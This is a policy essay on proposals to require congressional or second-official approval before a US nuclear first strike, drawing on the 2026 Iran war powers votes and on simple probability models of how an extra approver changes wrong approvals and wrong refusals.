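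No court has decided whether Congress can restrict the use of a weapon that is already in the arsenal. Mulligan found no case in which a court struck down a statute for interfering with the president's power to run military operations. This gives supporters of a restriction limited help, because judges usually decline to hear such disputes, finding that the person suing has no standing (no legal right to bring the case) or that the question is political. A court would also be very unlikely to rule in the time between a president's order and a launch.

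Congress's case looks strongest when a nuclear strike would start a war, and weakest when an enemy has already attacked the United States without using nuclear weapons. The bill would require a vote in both cases, even after a devastating conventional or biological attack. Mulligan thought limits on the president would be more likely to raise constitutional questions when the country was defending itself.

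The 2025 version may be slightly easier to defend legally because it cuts off money for a first strike, whereas the 2017 version forbade the president to carry one out. Congress has often ended or limited military operations through its control of spending. But it cannot use that control to take away a power that belongs only to the president, so the ban's legality still depends on whether ordering a first strike is such a power. A spending ban is also weaker against a single launch than against a long campaign. Congress could force Richard Nixon to stop bombing Cambodia in 1973 by cutting off funds because the bombing needed new money every month. Congress has already paid for the missiles a nuclear strike would use, and they are already in their silos.

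### Four practical objections

The bill has no exception for an imminent attack. If American intelligence saw an enemy fuelling its nuclear missiles, the president could strike them with conventional weapons but would need Congress's approval to use nuclear ones. An exception would be easy to write, but it could undo the whole bill if the president decided what counted as imminent. Blair had already noticed how ready the generals seemed to defer to the president on that question.

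Reformers of the war powers face the same difficulty with conventional force. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) supports bills that would let a president respond to a "concrete, specific, and immediate threat" but would cut off funds after 20 days unless Congress approved. It also describes how William Barr, as deputy attorney general, suggested that George H. W. Bush could fight the Gulf War without a vote by placing troops where Iraq might attack them and then acting in self-defence. A time limit reduces this temptation in a conventional war, but it would not restrain a nuclear strike, which would be over within the hour. Leaving the exception out therefore seems reasonable, though the consequences would be terrible if the intelligence were right and only a nuclear weapon could have destroyed the missiles in time.

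The argument that Congress is interfering with battlefield decisions is most persuasive when a war is already under way, but the existing safeguards are also weakest then, as Weaver conceded. Congress can act quickly. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorised force three days after the attacks of September 2001. But both votes followed attacks on American soil, and almost nobody opposed them. A vote on using nuclear weapons first would be bitterly divisive, and it would warn the enemy, who might hide its own weapons or fire them. Some reformers would rather have a second official agree to the order, as the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed.

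Critics also worry about deterrence. An adversary considering a conventional, chemical or biological attack may hold back partly because the president could respond with nuclear weapons, and the bill would make that threat less credible. The size of this effect depends on whether adversaries expect the president to obey the law. If they think he would ignore it, the threat stays credible, but the danger that Markey and Lieu want to remove also remains. The bill therefore can't provide real protection against a reckless first strike without weakening deterrence to some extent. It would not affect the threat of retaliation for a nuclear attack, as long as the two officials could confirm the attack in time.

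The bill would preserve the American promise to retaliate if someone attacked an ally with nuclear weapons. But the president could no longer threaten, without Congress, to answer a conventional invasion of an ally with nuclear weapons, as Eisenhower's commanders might have done in West Germany. Congress could still vote to defend an ally this way, but a small country beside a much stronger neighbour would probably find that less reassuring, and might even build its own nuclear weapons. This may be the bill's most serious drawback, although it matters less if allies already doubt that any president would start a nuclear war on their behalf.

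### Congress and the war with Iran

The bill would help only if Congress could restrain a president who wanted to use force. The war with Iran tested this. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and Congress had not authorised the war. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days. A ceasefire began in April. When the deadline arrived, Trump wrote to Congress that it did not apply because hostilities had "terminated", according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026).

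On 3 June the House voted 215 to 208 to direct Trump to remove American forces from the hostilities. The Senate agreed by 50 to 48 on 23 June, on its tenth attempt. Four Republicans voted in favour and two others were absent (ABC13 Houston, *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution*, 2026). It was the first time both chambers had passed such a resolution under the 1973 law (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026).

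The resolution did not stop the war, because it was a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without sending it to the president. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to withdraw forces when Congress passes one. But in a 1983 ruling on a different statute, the Supreme Court held that Congress can impose new legal duties only through a measure it sends to the president to sign or veto. No court has applied that ruling to the War Powers Resolution, but most lawyers expect that one would, according to *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026). The White House took the same view, and added that there were no hostilities left to end.

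Congress could have passed a joint resolution, which has the force of law, but Trump could have vetoed it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. With the same number of members voting as in June, an override would have needed 282 votes in the House, where the June resolution received 215, and 66 in the Senate, where it received 50.

Trump called the Senate vote "poorly timed and meaningless". In July he declared the ceasefire over and resumed the bombing. Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) reports that the administration notified Congress on 13 July. The administration seemed to be treating the new strikes as a new war, with a new 60-day clock. Just Security calls this "salami-slicing" and notes that administrations of both parties have done it. Ten days after the notification, the House voted again to halt the war,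 by 214 to 208, but the Senate rejected a similar measure by 47 to 49, according to Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026).

The Markey–Lieu bill would avoid part of this problem. A president can now start a war on his own, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to stop him. Under the bill, a president would need a majority in each chamber before using nuclear weapons first, and if Congress did nothing, the strike would be illegal. Whether a nuclear strike had taken place would also be harder to dispute than whether "hostilities" had ended. But Congress would first have to pass the bill, and a president could veto it. Even if it became law, a president could order a strike anyway and say that the law was unconstitutional, as the White House said of the War Powers Resolution. Officers would then have to choose between following the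 statute and following the advice of the president's lawyers.

The June votes may still have had some legal effect. Presidents often defend their power to use force by pointing out that Congress has long tolerated it, and Anderson argues that a resolution passed by both chambers weakens this claim. Such a resolution might also make judges more willing to hear a case, since some courts have said they would step in only if Congress and the president had reached an impasse. In September, after another attempt failed in the Senate, the advocacy group NIAC Action asked a court to declare the war unconstitutional (Hurowitz 2026, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*). A lawsuit could perhaps affect a war that lasts for months, but a nuclear strike would be over before a court could act.

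By then people were publicly voicing fears that Trump might use nuclear weapons against Iran. In September he threatened at the United Nations to "annihilate" the country, which critics took as a nuclear threat, according to Common Dreams' *'This Would Be a Nuclear Genocide'* (2026). In late October the disarmament campaign Back from the Brink and two physicians' groups collected signatures for a statement to Congress. In *Sign-on letter on Trump’s threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026), the campaign wrote of "multiple, troubling threats" to use the weapons after the midterm elections.

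By 30 October, more than 200 organisations had appealed to Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, warning that even one weapon "would destroy a taboo that has held since Nagasaki" (quoted in Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, 2026). Days later, the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson said that Trump might consider a nuclear strike, and people from across the political spectrum called on the president to rule one out (Common Dreams, *To Avoid 'Unconscionable Horror,' Trump Called to 'Unequivocally Rule Out' Nuclear Attack*, 2026). None of these appeals could bind him. The Markey–Lieu bill, which was not law, would have made such a strike illegal because Congress had not declared war on Iran.

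The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. In *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026), Anderson calculates that they will still lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster on their own, and will fall far short of the number needed to override a veto. He expects that they will have to attach any limits to bills that Trump wants badly enough to sign. Congress did this in Trump's first term, when it could not override his veto of a resolution on the war in Yemen but later put some limits into defence bills that he had to accept.

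Three senators are now trying something similar. On 1 December, while the Senate was negotiating a government funding bill due by 11 December, Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley announced an amendment to cut off money for the Iran war (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding*, 2026). Markey's amendment to the defence bill would have used the same method to restrict first use. A limit on nuclear weapons probably has a better chance of becoming law as an amendment than as a separate bill.

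## Requiring a second official to agree

Because a vote in Congress would be public and possibly slow, some reformers would instead require one or two senior officials to agree, since they could consider an order in secret within minutes or hours. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, professors at Columbia University, published the version of this proposal that later writers discuss most, five days after the Senate hearing of November 2017.

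### Two certificates for a first strike

At present the war room needs only the president's code before it sends an order. In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) propose requiring two certifications for any order to use nuclear weapons first. The defence secretary or a designee would certify that the order is valid, meaning that it came from the president, and the attorney general or a designee would certify that it is legal. The president would need neither certification "under conditions of enemy attack", so he could still retaliate alone.

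*Unchecked and Unbalanced?* (Singh, 2018) notes that both officials might certify a strike order they considered unwise. The defence secretary's certificate is a form of authentication by a more senior person, and the attorney general's covers only the law. In practice, a secretary who thought the president was acting rashly could argue with him or break the rule by withholding the certificate. But a secretary who followed the rule would have to certify a reckless order once he knew it was real.

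Betts and Waxman wanted to keep the military from carrying out an order that the president had barely thought about, and to keep officers from refusing an order because they doubted it or objected to it morally. They considered refusal dangerous because it damages civilian control of the military. With the certificates, officers would no longer have to judge the law for themselves. They could refuse if the attorney general had not signed, which would "put insubordination on firm legal footing". The attorney general would also decide case by case whether a president needs Congress's permission for a first strike.

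The certificates are also meant to protect the president's authority from impostors. An unhinged aide who carries the football might try to send an order in the president's name, or hackers might insert a false one into the command system. Betts and Waxman think this is unlikely but worth guarding against. Presidents have lost track of the card that identifies them. Knight-Boyle recounts that Bill Clinton reportedly misplaced his for months, and that the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after the 1981 attempt on his life.

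A stolen card would be much less useful if the defence secretary had to confirm the order with the president himself. The certificates would protect less against a false message sent further down the chain. Someone who obtained the launch codes from a military command post could send the crews an order without involving the president or either official, unless the message also needed a code from the two officials. A hacker who faked a missile attack might avoid the requirement, since it does not apply under attack.

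Blair considered this one of the strongest proposals for adding people to the chain of command, partly because of the growing danger that hackers would send false orders. But he warned that the attorney general would be a rubber stamp unless the government studied the legal questions much more deeply and drew firm guidelines in advance. He was probably right, because an attorney general who first considers the matter during a crisis would depend heavily on the president's account of the threat.

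### Other people, other powers

Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, has proposed a simpler version in a bill, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (H.R. 3564). It would ban spending on a first strike unless the defence secretary certified that the president's decision was "valid and legal", with no role for the attorney general. The secretary would have to send the certificate to five leaders of the House and Senate no more than seven days before the strike. The leaders would have no vote, and because the bill sets no minimum notice, they could receive the certificate minutes before the strike.

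The president would not need the certificate in a declared war, in response to a nuclear attack or in a "launch-on-warning scenario". Unlike the Markey–Lieu bill, this one deals clearly with missiles still in flight. But the launch-on-warning exception is very wide. It applies whenever American sensors detect "a missile" on course for the United States, a NATO country, Japan, South Korea or Australia, even if the missile isn't nuclear. A single conventional missile fired at South Korea would let the president order a first strike alone, and the bill doesn't say that the target must be the country that fired it. The certificate requirement could therefore lapse on the first day of a regional war, one of the cases in which Kehler thought a nuclear order most likely.

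Peters (2026), in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, sees some merit in the objections that the bill ties the president's hands and that its exception weakens it too much, but defends the bill as a first step and a basic safeguard.

Other reformers would require agreement from officials the president cannot fire. *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons* (Gronlund, Wright and Fetter, 2018) proposes that the war room carry out an order only if the next two people in the line of succession agree, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. The president alone would choose the strike, but either of them could veto it. They would judge whether the order was lawful and whether it was valid, including whether the president was mentally fit to give it.

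This rule would cover retaliation as well as first use. It relies on an existing system, in which the Federal Emergency Management Agency tracks everyone in the line of succession at all times so that launch authority can pass on quickly if the president dies. Gronlund and her colleagues argue that if the government trusts this system to find a new president during an attack, it should trust it to find two more people to take part in a launch decision. If the war room couldn't reach them in time, the president could act with one other person or alone. Three days before Donald Trump returned to office, Gronlund (2025) urged him in *Modify the US Policy of Sole Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons* to adopt the plan immediately.

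In *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2023), the lawyers David Jonas and Bryn McWhorter would require the vice president and the defence secretary to approve the strike itself, but only for first use. They would still let the president act alone if a conventional attack threatened the country's survival. They hope for a constitutional amendment eventually, with a statute in the meantime.

The most modest plan comes from Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, who lead the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In *The President and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), they proposed that every pre-planned strike option go through a full policy and legal review. The defence secretary would have to approve it after consulting the secretary of state, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. In a crisis, the president would consult senior officials and congressional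 leaders if there was time, but would not need their agreement.

An official who rejected an option in such a review could not stop a president from asking for it later. The rejection could delay the president, though, because Blair estimates that preparing a new option might take hours or days. Advance approval is a weak check on a determined president, but it is perhaps a good one on the planners because it would give civilians more control over the options in the black book.

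| Proposal | Who must agree | To what | When | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defence secretary and attorney general, or designees | The order is genuine and legal | First use, except under enemy attack | Gives officers a legal basis for not acting |
| Peters bill | Defence secretary | The decision is "valid and legal" | First use, with three exceptions | Makes spending on the strike illegal |
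| Gronlund and colleagues | Vice president and Speaker | The order is lawful and the president fit to give it | Any use, if the war room can reach them | Stops the war room from sending the order |
| Jonas and McWhorter | Vice president and defence secretary | The strike itself | First use | Leaves the strike unauthorised |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Defence secretary | Each pre-planned option | Long before a crisis | Keeps the option out of the plans |

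Blair also wanted a law requiring the defence secretary to brief congressional leaders on the war plans and on any change that brought the country closer to using them. If the planning went against the leaders' consensus, the secretary would have to tell the president, the vice president and the national security adviser. This would not block a launch order, but if a president went beyond what the leaders supported, the vice president would have some warning and could consider whether to invoke the 25th Amendment.

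### The case for leaving the president unconstrained

Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks all such limits are a mistake. In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, Whitlark (2019) argues that a single decision maker can act faster and more secretly than the 535 members of Congress. She also draws on what scholars call the always/never dilemma, which is that nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off by accident or without authority. If other people could hold up an order, enemies might doubt that the weapons would always work. They might try to take advantage or even strike first, and nervous allies might build weapons of their own.

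Most of this is an argument against involving Congress. Whitlark accepts that involving two cabinet members would probably take less time, but she thinks it would still add delays and complications. She also thinks it may be unnecessary, because defence officials and lawyers already help prepare the plans.

The reply about delay is fairly strong, because Betts and Waxman would leave the president free to retaliate. Singh adds that modern communications should make it easy to reach the two officials, and that a short delay before a first strike seems harmless in most cases. The exception he allows is when the president believes an enemy is about to launch, because even minutes could matter then. Exempting imminent attacks would bring back the problem of who decides what is imminent.

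It is less clear that the officials would duplicate what lawyers do now. The lawyers may have approved an option years earlier, and nobody has to agree that the circumstances they had in mind exist when the president orders its use.

The dispute about timing reflects a deeper disagreement about what "never" should cover. In the always/never dilemma, "never" covers accidents and unauthorised launches. A reckless order from the president is authorised, so an official who blocked it would make the weapons less reliable. Reformers think "never" should cover that order too. Faster communications would not settle this, because Whitlark and the reformers disagree about whose judgement the system should serve.

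Whitlark would still give leaders better education about nuclear weapons and more practice making decisions under stress, and she would have the defence secretary and the attorney general consult Congress in peacetime. Jonas and McWhorter answer that consultation cannot be a real safeguard, because the president is free to ignore it. Whitlark points to the 25th Amendment as the remedy for a clearly illegal order. But the cabinet would need time to use it, and a required certificate is one of the few things that could give it that time.

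### Would an appointee really refuse?

Knight-Boyle is much more critical of sole authority than Whitlark, yet she concludes that generic proposals for two-person control "don't hold up under scrutiny". An unelected defence secretary would in effect hold a veto over an elected president, which she considers a constitutional and democratic problem. She also doubts that a presidential appointee would provide much of a check, and gives Pete Hegseth, defence secretary when she was writing, as an example.

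A concurrence rule has to work with whoever holds the office, and the president decides whether that is an independent person or a loyal one. The rule is therefore open to both complaints, although it is hard to make both about the same official. A veto takes something away from the voters' choice only if the official would use it, and an official who would use it is not a weak check. Singh also worries that the rule might encourage presidents to appoint "hacks" and relatives. He proposes that the Senate examine nominees more carefully, which would help only if senators were willing to reject some.

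Singh answers the democratic objection by arguing that the two officials would only confirm that the order was genuine and legal, and the president would still decide whether to strike. This limited role makes the Betts–Waxman plan easier to defend than the Jonas–McWhorter plan, under which the defence secretary could reject a lawful order because he disagreed with it. It also makes the plan less useful in the case that worried Weaver, an erratic president during a war, because lawyers can justify much more in wartime and a certificate of legality might not be hard to get.

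Knight-Boyle also points out that the second official might be dead, out of reach or unable to agree with the president, leaving the United States unable to respond to an attack. This would be a decisive objection to a rule that covered retaliation and had no fallback, but none of the main proposals is such a rule. Betts and Waxman exempt responses to enemy attacks, the Peters bill exempts responses to nuclear attacks and missile warnings, and Gronlund's plan lets the president decide alone if nobody else is available.

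Peters says the defence secretary "will almost certainly be reachable during a crisis". Blair gives evidence that advisers often missed emergency calls, but those calls followed sudden missile launches. Before a first strike there would usually be time to find someone, and if there wasn't, the strike could wait. A fallback also has a drawback, because under Gronlund's plan someone in the war room would have to decide when to stop trying to reach the Speaker, perhaps with an impatient president on the line.

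Officials could also argue over whether the exemptions apply. Knight-Boyle asks who would decide that "conditions of enemy attack" exist, and fears that the argument could cause delay and confuse the chain of command. Betts and Waxman do not define the phrase. Peters defines his exceptions, but so broadly that the certificate might rarely be necessary.

Gronlund and her colleagues make what may be the most damaging criticism of the Betts–Waxman plan. A president could fire an official who refused to certify the order, and keep firing the replacements until one agreed. Allowing designees to certify the order makes this easier, since someone is always ready to step in.

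Singh replies with an example from October 1973, when Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy, but the third official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The episode, known as the "Saturday Night Massacre", permanently weakened Nixon's presidency. Singh thinks the prospect of a similar crisis would discourage a president from forcing through a reckless strike, and that a political crisis would be "infinitely preferable" to a nuclear massacre.

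The example supports Gronlund at least as much as Singh. Nixon had to go through only three people in one evening to get what he wanted, and the political damage came afterwards. The prospect of such damage might deter a president, but if it didn't, the damage would come too late to prevent a nuclear strike. Two resignations would at least alert other people, including the officers waiting for the certificate.

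A president could also abolish the requirement. Betts and Waxman would prefer that the executive branch adopt it, and Knight-Boyle objects that a new administration could easily overturn any internal rule. But Gronlund told Trump that later presidents would find it difficult to reverse. Knight-Boyle is right about the law, since nobody could stop a president from withdrawing his own order. But the president would have to withdraw it before the strike, and other people would probably notice. An internal rule therefore protects better against a president who acts on impulse than against one who plans ahead.

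A statute would be harder to remove, though a president might veto it or, as Singh concedes, ignore it as unconstitutional. Congress may not have the power to dictate the chain of command, so Blair suggested that it could instead withhold money for new nuclear weapons until the Pentagon devised its own rule for involving more people.

Knight-Boyle ends by suggesting that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist. She means this as a criticism of keeping the weapons, and sees eliminating them as the only real solution. Her case is persuasive against requiring a second official to agree to every launch, but weaker against requiring it only for first use, where a failure to agree would keep the United States from starting a nuclear war that day.

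### Russia, Pakistan and other nuclear states

Some other countries do not give one person sole launch authority, but there is little public evidence about their arrangements. In a rough classification from 2018, Singh puts Britain, France and North Korea near the United States at the centralised end of a scale, and describes decisions in China, Israel, India and Pakistan as more collective. The classification does not establish which officials could block others.

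Russia reportedly involves three people in a launch. Requiring all three to agree would be a much stronger check than anything in the American system, but if two of them only passed on the president's order, their role would be little more than authentication. Singh places Russia somewhere in the middle and says it is difficult to identify exactly who has authority.

Pakistan gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to a committee, but a committee restrains its most powerful member only if he cannot act without the others' votes. It is reasonably certain that some nuclear states have more collective rules than the United States does, but much less certain that those rules would hold in a war, because no country except the United States has ever used nuclear weapons in one.

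### Choosing the second person

The president can dismiss most of the officials who know the most about nuclear war. The defence secretary, for example, understands the plans and is usually easy to reach, but the president can fire him. The president can also fire the attorney general, and Jonas and McWhorter object that the attorney general isn't involved in military matters from day to day. His lack of military involvement matters less if his only task is to judge the law, but they would rather the president simply took advice from the Pentagon's own lawyers.

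The vice president is elected, and the president cannot fire him. He has his own nuclear football and would have to make the same decisions if the president died, so there is already good reason to prepare him for them. His weakness is political loyalty, because he owes his place to the president.

The Speaker is more independent. When the other party controls the House, Gronlund's plan would normally require the president to get a political opponent's agreement. An opponent is less likely to share the president's mistakes, so a second approval would reduce the risk of error more, but an opponent may also refuse for partisan reasons. Jonas and McWhorter reject the Speaker because they fear leaks and political bargaining. They also reject Supreme Court justices, because justices are used to taking months over a decision and have no military training.

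A larger group can still act when a member is absent, provided the rule doesn't require everyone to agree. Jonas and McWhorter describe a proposal that would require approval from a majority of six congressional leaders, so four could approve a strike while the other two were out of reach. But six people are more likely to leak a secret than one, and they might not know much about nuclear weapons.

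Requiring both the vice president and the defence secretary to agree seems a better compromise for first use. The secretary provides the expertise, and firing him would not remove the vice president's veto. But both might be too loyal to refuse, and neither is from outside the administration.

Nuclear policy expert Jon Wolfsthal has suggested a rule that could make it less useful for a president to fire an official who refuses to agree. According to an excerpt in Hot Air's *Nuclear war shouldn't be up to any one person* (2022), the president would need the agreement of a Senate-confirmed official, such as the defence secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. If the Senate had not yet confirmed anyone to either post, the decision might go to the Speaker or the president pro tempore of the Senate. This fallback seems to be meant for the first days of a new administration. If it also applied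 after a dismissal, a president who fired the defence secretary could not turn to an acting replacement. He would have to ask the chairman, and if he fired the chairman too, he would need the agreement of a congressional leader, whom he could not fire.

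## How much a second approval reduces the risk of error

Any rule for approving an action can fail by letting people act when they should not (a wrong approval) or by stopping them from acting when they should (a wrong refusal). Adding a second approver makes wrong approvals rarer and wrong refusals more common. The size of both effects depends mainly on whether the second official forms his own judgement and whether the leader can replace him.

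### The always/never dilemma

The nuclear version of this trade-off is the always/never dilemma, which Whitlark used to argue against limits on the president. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits the name to Peter Feaver. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told senators how the government tries to ensure that the weapons always work and never go off by accident. It spends enormous sums on communications that could survive a devastating attack, and it fits warheads with sensors that prevent a detonation unless the weapon has gone through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and changing altitude of a real attack.

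Measures that serve one of these aims can work against the other. Eisenhower's advance authorisations allowed a response even if an enemy killed the president, but they also made it more likely that someone would use a weapon by mistake in the confusion of battle. A second approval might stop a reckless order, but it might also stop a necessary one if the second official is mistaken or can't be reached.

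Feaver thought the best balance changes with technology and with the country's adversaries. He also warned of a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find ways round them, possibly without their superiors' knowledge. If a second signature threatened to delay urgent orders, staff might ask the second signer to sign a form in advance.

### One approver, two or several

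In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built a general model of this problem. They assumed that everyone sometimes accepts bad projects and rejects good ones, and compared two extreme ways of organising people. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve a project, even if another has already rejected it. With equally competent people, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

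Suppose each person approves a mistaken order 5 per cent of the time and blocks a correct one 10 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a nuclear launch. If two people judge independently, requiring both to approve cuts the chance that a mistaken order is approved from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.05), but raises the chance that a correct order is blocked from 10 per cent to 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

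| Who must approve | Wrong approvals (per cent) | Wrong refusals (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 5 | 10 |
| The leader and one official | 0.25 | 19 |
| Either of two people | 9.75 | 1 |
| Any two of three people | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| The leader and either of two officials | 0.5 | 10.9 |

Requiring one more official to agree prevents 4.75 wrong strikes for every 100 occasions when a strike would be wrong, but it also prevents nine more strikes for every 100 occasions when one would be right. If both kinds of occasion were equally common, the rule would be worth having as long as a wrong strike did at least about twice as much harm as a wrong refusal. For first use, most people would probably say a wrong strike does far more harm than that, and occasions when using nuclear weapons first would be right are surely rare. A 19 per cent chance of failing to retaliate is harder to accept,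 since deterrence depends on the enemy expecting a response.

A committee can make fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong refusals than one person, as the row for any two of three people shows. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given that each extra evaluation takes resources. For nuclear weapons, however, a two-of-three rule would let two members order a strike over the president's objection. Requiring approval from both the leader and at least one of two officials avoids this. In the example, this rule removes nine-tenths of the wrong approvals and adds very few wrong refusals, but only if both officials are as careful as the figures assume.

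When any one member of a group can act alone, the risk of error rises as the group grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want the common good but estimate the value of an action with some random error. If each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of their cases *p* is about 16 per cent, and with four people the chance that somebody acts is about half. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. In 1859, for example, many Australians could have brought wild rabbits into the country, and one landowner who thought that a few "could do little harm" did so.

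The same formula applies in reverse when any one person can block an action, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Bostrom and his colleagues advise anyone with a veto to ask how good the action would probably be, given that everyone else supports it and only they have doubts. This would reduce the 19 per cent of wrong refusals, but it would also lead an official to approve more bad orders. The advice seems better suited to a committee choosing among ordinary projects than to a nuclear launch, where the second official's role is to refuse alone if necessary.

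Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that people who defied their peers have often done good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have been useful on balance in societies that were otherwise too deferential. The second reply fits a military chain of command well, because the Air Force trains launch crews to carry out orders by reflex. Crews are already strongly biased against refusing, so an occasional refusal by one person is less worrying than one would conclude from the model alone.

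### A second official who defers

The 0.25 per cent figure is right only if the leader's opinion doesn't influence the second official's judgement. If the official is a loyal appointee who agrees to 80 per cent of wrong orders, the risk falls only from 5 per cent to 4 per cent.

There are no nuclear data on how often a second official would defer, but hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. The rate with two nurses was 29 per cent lower, as if the second nurse had let through about 71 per cent of the errors. That is much closer to the deferential official in the example than to the independent one. Some of those errors may have happened at a stage that no check could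 catch, so the second nurses may have been more careful than this suggests.

The effect is probably small because the second nurse usually knows what the first one found. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses doing more than 90 per cent of the required double-checks, but only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. The review recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and not look at her colleague's result until she has finished.

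A defence secretary might take much more care over a nuclear strike than a nurse takes over a routine dose, but he would also have more reason to defer, because the president is his boss and has usually stated a choice first. To copy the nurses' remedy, he would need to review the intelligence himself and reach a view before hearing the president's. That takes time, and Feaver argued that the best reforms to nuclear command give the president and his advisers more of it.

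Even an official who is willing to refuse can share the leader's mistake if both rely on the same information. Suppose two of the leader's five wrong orders in every 100 come from false intelligence that would persuade anybody. The second official would approve both of those and 5 per cent of the other three, so the risk of a wrong order being approved would be 2.15 per cent. Adding a third official with the same briefing would barely reduce it. Someone with different sources or a different political outlook might help more than another expert from the same organisation.

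A second approver could even increase the risk of error. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites can increase the danger, because guards may leave the work to one another and managers who feel better protected may take more risks. In the example, a leader who expected the deferential official to catch his mistakes might become less careful and give wrong orders 7 per cent of the time instead of 5. The official would let through 80 per cent of them, so the total risk would be 5.6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent without a second official.

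In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Matthew Bunn accepted that people do not behave like independent spare parts, but replied that this shows only that planners must think carefully about numbers, and that extra guards might still bring a substantial benefit. The same is true of approvers. If the second official is independent, the leader would have to become much more careless to cancel out the benefit. If the official agrees to 80 per cent of wrong orders, a rise in the leader's error rate from 5 per cent to 6.25 per cent would be enough.

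### Trying one official after another

A second approval reduces the risk less if the leader can remove the official who gives it. Suppose the second official would approve 30 per cent of the leader's mistaken decisions. If the leader can ask only him, the risk is 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5 per cent. If the leader can dismiss him and try two successors, the chance that at least one of the three agrees is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, and the total risk rises to about 3.3 per cent. With unlimited replacements, it would approach the original 5 per cent. The rule would formally remain a hierarchy, but it would work like one of Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchies, in which a project rejected by one person goes to the next.

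In the Saturday Night Massacre of 20 October 1973, Nixon turned to three Justice Department officials in succession to dismiss Archibald Cox, a prosecutor who had insisted that the White House obey a court order. The attorney general had appointed Cox under a department regulation that allowed his removal only for "extraordinary improprieties", and the government admitted that he had committed none. Nixon therefore needed whoever was running the department to dismiss him. After the first two officials refused, Nixon (1973), in *Letter Directing the Acting Attorney General To Discharge the Director*, told Bork, the third in line, that the government "cannot function if employees of the Executive Branch are free to ignore" the president's instructions.

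Unlike in the example, the three men did not decide independently, and they were not equally likely to refuse. Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, had personally assured Congress that they would not interfere with the prosecutor, and Bork had not. Bork also knew that the other two had already gone. He later said that he had meant to resign after firing Cox, but that Richardson and Ruckelshaus persuaded him to stay for the good of the department. Each departure can make the next official more reluctant to leave, if he fears that nobody will be left to run the department, or more willing to refuse, since he would not be the first. This single case from 1973 cannot show which effect is usually stronger.

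The court ruled too late to make much difference. On 14 November, 25 days after the dismissal, federal judge Gesell (1973) ruled in *Nader v. Bork* that the dismissal was illegal because the regulation had the force of law. Bork had revoked the regulation three days after firing Cox and brought back an almost identical one within three weeks, which Gesell called "simply a ruse". But Gesell did not reinstate Cox, who had not asked for his job back and whose successor had already started work. Gesell's holding that the department had to follow its own regulation gives some support to those who want an internal rule on nuclear launches.

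The new regulation added that, even for extraordinary improprieties, the department could not remove the prosecutor unless the president found a "consensus" for removal among certain congressional leaders. This gave a say to people the president could not dismiss. Giving a nuclear veto to the vice president or the Speaker is attractive mainly for the same reason.

### The risk over many decisions

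A small chance of error on each decision becomes a large chance of at least one error over many decisions. Presidents have rarely had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but an approval board in an AI project might rule on dozens of training runs and releases. If a leader deciding alone had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving each of 40 proposals that should be rejected, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. If an independent second official also had to approve, and this reduced the risk to 0.25 per cent each time, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

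| Arrangement | Risk per decision (per cent) | Risk over 40 decisions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 5 | 87 |
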